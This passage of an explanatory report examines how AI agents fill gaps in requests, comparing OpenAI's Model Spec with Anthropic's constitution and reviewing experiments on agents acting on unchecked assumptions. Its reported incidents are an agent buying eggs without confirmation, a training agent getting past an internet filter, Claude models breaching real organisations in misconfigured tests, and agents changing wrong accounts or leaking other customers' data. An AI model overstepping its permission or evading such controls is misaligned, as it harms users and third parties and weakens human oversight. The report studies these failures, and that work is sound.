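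A second question is harder to defend when the user has declined to answer the first. If a traveller tells the clerk, "I don't mind, just give me a train," the clerk should choose one.

Luo and colleagues' simulated users can't be annoyed, so the test doesn't measure how much these extra questions would burden a real person. Wang and colleagues tried their method on volunteers, who rated their satisfaction with it 4.2 out of 5. But the volunteers were experienced users of language models and may have been more patient than someone setting an alarm late at night. The number of unnecessary questions also varied widely between systems. With the same instructions to ask when needed, GPT-4 asked 0.16 irrelevant or repeated questions per request with missing information, while Gemini 1.5, using a different planning method, asked 5.34.

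Some of the questions that these tests reward may be unnecessary too. Luo and colleagues include "I need the weather forecast for New York" among their ambiguous requests because it doesn't mention a time, so a model that answers it at once loses marks. But most people who say this probably want to know about today or the next few days. A program that shows the week's forecast, starting today, would satisfy nearly all of them without asking a question.

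## What developers tell models to assume, and where agents overstep

A language model picks up most of its defaults in training, but its developer can also write some down. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, have each published a long document on how their models should behave. Both cover requests that leave something out, mostly by describing how a model should work out what the user wants. They contain few fixed readings like the ATIS rule for "morning".

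### Two documents on reading a request

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a set of instructions to its models. This report quotes the version of 27 October 2025, which OpenAI has since revised. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, the update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The notes mention no change to the rules on when to guess and when to ask. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026.

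| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | Consider the intent and context as well as the literal wording | Find the most plausible reading, neither too literal nor too liberal |
| Goals behind the request | Keep them in mind, but don't pursue them unasked | Serve them, for example by pointing out other bugs without necessarily fixing them |
| Unstated standards | Assume the preferences of an average, reasonable person | Meet standards the user would expect, such as keeping to the same programming language |
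| When to ask | When a wrong assumption would cost more than the question | When the request is genuinely ambiguous |

The constitution gives examples of two ways to misread a request. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" probably wants a few to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want the argument changed, so rewriting it would be too liberal.

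OpenAI also gives examples, two of which look similar but call for different responses. A user who asks about popular colleges in Rochester should get an answer about Rochester, New York, with an offer to look at a different Rochester. A user who asks for the roster of "the Giants" should get a question, because there are Giants in San Francisco, New York and Tokyo. A wrong guess would waste about the same amount of reading in either case, so the difference is presumably in the odds of guessing right, since no one team is the obvious Giants. If the model remembers that the user supports San Francisco, it should give that team's roster without asking.

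OpenAI ranks its instructions by how easy they are to override. Context alone can override a *guideline*, such as the one against swearing when a user asks for a realistic pirate. Some other defaults change only if a user or developer explicitly says so, and no one can override *root* rules. The advice on when to guess and when to ask is a guideline, so a user who is plainly in a hurry can override it without mentioning it. The rules about what an agent may do without permission are root rules.

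A model could in theory work out many defaults from broader principles. OpenAI writes them down partly because it thinks that working them out for every request would be impractical and would make the model harder to predict.

### "Book me a train to Montreal"

Suppose our traveller types "Book me a train to Montreal" at 14:05 to an agent that can pay with her card. She hasn't specified the day, train, seat class, price or whether she wants a return journey.

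The nearest example in the Model Spec is a business trip to London. The user gives the dates, the departure airport and the part of town, and tells the assistant to go ahead and book everything through a saved account. Before spending anything, the assistant still lists what it is about to do, including details the user never mentioned, such as non-stop flights and a $4,000 limit, and asks whether to proceed.

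An agent that followed this example would look up the trains and then write something like "I'll buy one standard seat on today's 14:30 express, which arrives at 18:50, for up to $90. Shall I go ahead?" In one message, the agent states its assumptions, asks for confirmation, and tells her about the express.

Another passage seems to allow the agent to skip the question. When an action is logically necessary to fulfil a request, OpenAI wants the assistant to announce it but doesn't require it to wait for approval. Booking a train requires buying or reserving a seat. The two passages are compatible if we separate permission to spend from the choice of what to buy. "Book me a train" authorises the agent to buy a ticket but doesn't settle which one. If she had asked for the cheapest seat on today's 14:30, the agent could reasonably have bought it without asking.

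The constitution leads to much the same reply. Buying a seat on the 14:10 just because it is first in the timetable would be too literal, and adding a hotel would be too liberal. Her goal is to be in Montreal, so Claude should mention the express. By analogy with the other bugs, it might mention that she has no return ticket, but it shouldn't buy one. Anthropic also advises Claude that the best time to pause for confirmation is usually just before an action that is hard to undo, and buying a non-refundable ticket is a small example.

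If she doesn't answer and 14:30 is approaching, both companies prefer an action she can undo. Anthropic suggests that Claude keep working while it waits, and make its choices clear and reversible. OpenAI asks for assumptions that would be acceptable in every plausible case. A free hold on a seat would satisfy both, but a non-refundable ticket for today wouldn't, because she may be going on Sunday.

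In the London example, the assistant lists six items and asks for one answer, so the traveller can approve a mistake she hasn't noticed. Older travel programs had the same weakness, as when the caller in SRI's flight-booking demonstration approved a trip to the wrong city. OpenAI is aware of a related danger, that users who have to confirm too many trivial things will start to confirm everything automatically. Asking one question instead of six reduces that danger, but the traveller still has to read what she is approving.

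These describe how the models should behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its document, and agents still score well below perfect on benchmarks that require them to decide whether to act.

### What silence permits

A request also leaves out most of what the agent is allowed to do. The traveller hasn't said whether it may spend money, read her calendar or e-mail her sister in Montreal. The agent may do all three if her silence counts as permission, but it can't even buy the ticket if each action needs her explicit authorisation.

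People use both defaults. A visitor to a public park may sit on any bench without a sign, but a friend who borrows your card to buy you a train ticket shouldn't use it to buy himself lunch, even though you never told him not to.

If an agent may do anything the user hasn't forbidden, she has to think of every harmful thing it might do, and she will forget some, as Alice forgot lava. She only has to think of what the task needs if the agent may do just what she has allowed, but that could include steps as small as opening the timetable, and an agent that asked permission for every step would be useless.

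OpenAI's compromise is for the assistant to treat a request as permission for whatever the request logically requires, and to ask before doing anything it doesn't clearly imply. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user is having trouble with a colleague. The assistant may suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never message the colleague itself, however much that might help.

For bigger jobs, OpenAI wants the assistant and the user to agree on a *scope of autonomy*, which it compares to a consultant's written agreement with a client. OpenAI added this principle on 12 September 2025, along with one on controlling side effects. The scope covers which goals the assistant may pursue, how much money and time it may use, and when it must stop and ask. It also sets an expiry time, after which the assistant must stop until the user confirms a new expiry time. Any program that the assistant gives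 part of the work to must keep to the same limits.

If a scope doesn't list an action, the agent may not take it. This is the closed-world assumption again, and it is reasonable here because whoever writes a scope is trying to list everything the agent may do. It doesn't suit a request like "Book me a train to Montreal," because the user isn't trying to list everything she wants.

When a request leaves out a detail, OpenAI wants the model to weigh the downsides of guessing wrong against those of asking. If an action requires permission the model doesn't have, the model shouldn't take it, even if it seems to be in the user's best interest. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) combines the two ideas, describing agents that fill in details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

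Anthropic's constitution relies more on prediction. It says, among other things, that Claude should not take high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. The second condition resembles "she would have said so", except that the agent has to imagine her answer to a question nobody asked. This covers cases that no list would include, but an agent trained to finish tasks may be too ready to imagine that she would say yes.

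### A dozen eggs

In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that its columnist Geoffrey Fowler had asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that could use websites, to find him cheap eggs. Operator found some and bought them for about $31, including delivery.

Judging by what it did, Operator seems to have taken "find" to include "buy". That was a plausible guess about his goal, since people who ask for the cheapest eggs usually want eggs, and a plan recogniser like Allen's would have predicted a purchase. But he could want eggs without wanting a program to choose the shop, accept the delivery charge and pay. He needed to see the price first, because he had asked in order to find a low one.

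Operator assumed the user wanted it to buy the eggs, though he hadn't said so, and then skipped the confirmation that OpenAI explicitly required before a purchase. If it had made only the first mistake, it would have asked him to approve the very high price for a dozen eggs, and he would have said no.

The scope and side-effect principles came seven months later. Under them, the agent clearly should have asked before buying the eggs, because it could find eggs without buying them. But Operator already had a rule that would have prevented the purchase. It lacked a way to enforce that rule when the model failed to follow it.

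She and colleagues designed a check of this kind, called ProvenanceGuard, which sits between an agent and its tools and examines each action before it happens. It tests whether the tool suits the request, whether the details given to the tool come from something the agent was told or found, and whether the request has another plausible reading. The first test would catch an agent about to send Daniel $30 when asked to request $30 from him. The third is meant to catch an agent that pays a bill when the user said only to "handle" it.

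They compared it with the simpler method of having a language model judge whether an action looks right. On one set of tests, the error rate for actions that should have been stopped fell from 44.3% to 2.1%. On another, which simulates office work, it fell only from 32.4% to 18.7%. The new check also interrupted only 13.0% of the office tasks that the agent was completing successfully, compared with 31.2% for the simpler method. A user who is interrupted needlessly in almost a third of successful tasks may well turn the check off.

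### Filling a silence and breaking a rule

An agent can overstep by disobeying an instruction as well as by making a bad assumption. If a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and it deletes a file she never mentioned, it has assumed she wouldn't mind. But if she told it to keep that file, a better default wouldn't have helped, because she had already said what she wanted.

Developers reported several cases of overstepping in 2026, not all of the same kind. In September, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model hadn't reliably kept to its authorised scope in internal tests. That description could mean that the model made bad assumptions or that it ignored instructions. The difference would matter to a user, who can guard against bad assumptions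 by giving fuller instructions, but not against a model that ignores them.

In another, clearer OpenAI case from that month, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The filter was there to limit what the agent could reach, so the problem wasn't a wrong default assumption.

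A wrong default assumption may have led to the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. Claude models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that were set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. If the models weren't told which systems were outside the test, they treated whatever they could reach as part of it. OpenAI's default for this situation is that its models should act as though their actions have real effects unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even when they are probably in a simulation.

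### Weighing the odds or checking regardless

Agents also make assumptions about the records they are about to change. Suppose a user asks an agent to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The phrase "the flight reservation" implies there is only one. The search tool returns one, but it may be built to return only the first match.

Under the clerk's threshold rule, whether to ask depends on the odds. Suppose one name in 200 has two reservations and the agent picks the wrong one half the time. Acting without asking then goes wrong once in 400 requests. If a question takes ten seconds of the user's time, it is worth asking only if a wrong cancellation is worse than losing 4,000 seconds. An agent that can reverse the cancellation should go ahead without asking.

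Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, reject this calculation. They argue that an agent may act only if every claim behind the action meets one of three conditions:

- **The agent has seen that it is true.** For example, a search that lists every match has returned just one.
- **The user has answered.** The agent raised the doubt, and the user named a reservation or told it to go ahead anyway.
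- **The agent has disclosed the doubt in time.** It cancelled one reservation and mentioned the other while the user could still reverse the cancellation.

It doesn't matter how likely the claim is. If a search tool returns only the first match, the agent can never confirm that there is only one reservation, so it has to ask or disclose every time, even though 199 times out of 200 there is no second one.

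Zhao and colleagues start from the study of *presupposition*, what a speaker takes for granted. If you say you have to pick up your sister, I will normally accept that you have one, although you never told me so. The philosopher David Lewis held that listeners supply a missing presupposition as long as nobody objects. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a tool's output can count as an objection. They also cite a 1958 summary of American agency law, under which an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on one of them.

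The case for their standard is stronger when the odds are unknown. An agent that sees only the first match can't learn how often it misses a second one, and language models tend to be overconfident. The calculation can also leave out people who aren't in the conversation. If the agent cancels another Sophia Silva's flight, she bears the loss but doesn't benefit from the ten seconds saved.

However, a rule that ignores probability can't separate doubts worth raising from those that waste time. A user who has answered the same pointless question 199 times may not read the 200th properly, so OpenAI's concern about automatic confirmation applies here.

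The two positions often agree, because when a second search takes the agent only a moment and doesn't bother the user, weighing the pros and cons also favours searching. They differ when no search can settle the matter and the agent has to either interrupt the user or act on a guess.

The standard also doesn't require an agent to ask our traveller which train she wants just because several fit her request. "Book me *a* train to Montreal" presupposes only that there is a train she can take, which the agent can look up. "Cancel *the* train to Montreal" presupposes that she has exactly one booking, so an agent that finds two must ask. The standard is for checking presuppositions, so it doesn't cover preferences, such as whether she would rather take the express.

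### One record in view and another behind it

Zhao and colleagues tested what agents do in such cases. They wrote 16 tasks like the Silva cancellation, each with a search tool, a tool for opening a record and one irreversible action. The agents' instructions described only their role. The researchers kept the request the same and changed the search results. They ran 36 older models, 80 times under each condition. They ran three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, only under selected conditions, including those in the table.

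| What exists and what the search returns | Older models that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, returned | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two, only the first returned | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two, only the first returned, and the tool's description mentions this limit | 84% | 38–81% |
| Two, only the first returned, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two, the first returned with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
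| Two, both returned | 20% | 0% |

The fifth row is the most surprising. A count of two contradicts the assumption of a single reservation as firmly as a list of both does, but the older models still acted more than half the time. Most could report the count correctly when asked separately. Agents could find the second reservation with one more search, and they rarely acted in runs where they opened it. That doesn't prove that opening it stopped them from acting, because the agents chose whether to look.

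The newest models always opened the second reservation when they saw a count. When nothing hinted at a second reservation, they acted about as often as when there was only one. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every search gives the same results whether there are one or two matching records, an agent must act equally often in both situations before it asks its first question. Neither a more capable model nor a warning in its instructions can change this. The agent can become more cautious with everyone, but not only with the users who have two matching records.

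The researchers tried a warning that limited the agent to what the user's words authorised, so that silence meant no. When there were two reservations, the warning cut the older models' rate of acting from 54% to 9%. But it also made most of them more than 20 percentage points less likely to act when there was only one reservation and no reason to hesitate.

More reasoning helped one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It opened the second reservation in under 10% of runs at low reasoning effort and in over 90% at high effort. At high effort, it acted in fewer than 5% of the runs with two reservations and in nearly all of those with one.

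Thirteen of the older models were also tested on a version in which they could undo the action. Agents that had held back before acted more often, which is sensible if they tell the user about the doubt. But of the 12 that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs.

### When the user vouches for it

In a second set of tasks, the user made a claim that the agent could check. In one, the user asked the agent to delete a folder called "Q3 Drafts" and said, "It is empty." In some runs the folder contained one item.

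The older models were fairly good at noticing when a folder the user had called empty wasn't. The 27 that reliably deleted the folder when it really was empty deleted it in an average of 28% of runs when the search showed a count of one item, and listing the item made little difference. When the user didn't claim that the folder was empty, they deleted it in 67% of runs with a count of one. Those deletions weren't necessarily mistakes, because people do delete folders with things in them. By saying that the folder was empty, the user gave the agent something to check and indicated that the contents mattered.

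The same kind of remark had the opposite effect on the reservations. When the user added "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" and the search showed a count of two, the older models acted more often than without the remark, in 78% of runs compared with 65%. (These figures cover the 18 models that acted reliably when there was only one match.)

Zhao and colleagues think the older models checked what the user said about the record in front of them, but trusted claims about any other record unless they could see it. This is only one possible explanation, because the two sets of tasks differ in several other ways, including their subjects and wording. It would also explain the difference between a count and a list. If it is right, the older models had the same trouble as the clerk with the express, since an alternative had little influence until somebody put it in view.

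### Two customers with the same name

Zhao and colleagues used tau-bench, an existing test in which an agent serves a shop's customers, to see whether a hidden record does damage in a longer conversation. The test's lookup tool finds customers by name and zip code and returns the first match. No two customers in the original test share both, so the first match is always the only one. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to each of 87 tasks, and had 13 older models handle each task with a simulated customer who knew her own street. They then tried other versions of the tool.

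| What the lookup returns | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only match, with no second customer | – | – | 66.0% |
| The first match, which is the other customer | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| Both matches | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Both matches, with streets partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Nothing until the customer gives a matching street | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

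When the other customer came first, the agents cancelled or changed that customer's orders in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning the account. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Showing both accounts reduced this but meant the agents could reveal the other customer's data. When part of each address was hidden, the problem arose instead when the agent asked which account was right, and it read out the other customer's street name in almost two thirds of the conversations where this could happen.

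A question helps only if the answer can distinguish between the accounts. In two thirds of the original tasks, the customer had been given only a name and a zip code. The two newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. Ten of those changes followed an answer that couldn't single out an account, and none followed an answer that did.

The zeros in the last row follow from the tool's design, provided the customer gives her real street. Anyone who knows her street could give it, so a real shop would still have to check who was asking.

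Because the researchers added the second customer, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens, and the two positions differ on whether that matters. Suppose one customer in 1,000 shares a name and zip code with another, and the wrong one comes first half the time. At the rate in the table, an agent would change the wrong account about once in 7,750 conversations. Asking every customer for her street, at ten seconds each, would take about 21 hours of customers' time for each wrong change prevented. Someone weighing that time against the harm might reasonably decide not to ask, at least for a shop that can reverse a cancelled order, but Zhao and colleagues' standard would still require the agent to ask.

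A better tool removes most of the disagreement. In the example they print, the lookup reports that two customers match and that it needs a street address. If the agent asks for the address only in that case, it doesn't have to ask the other 999 customers. But the agent's developer has to know that a lookup can omit a second match, which isn't always obvious. Zhao and colleagues had a language model examine the code of 418 lookup tools. Among those that developers can plug into their own agents and that limit how many results they return, about two in five didn't indicate when they had left some out. Nearly all of these allow at least ten results, so they would show both Sophia Silvas, but an agent searching for a more common name could still miss the right one.
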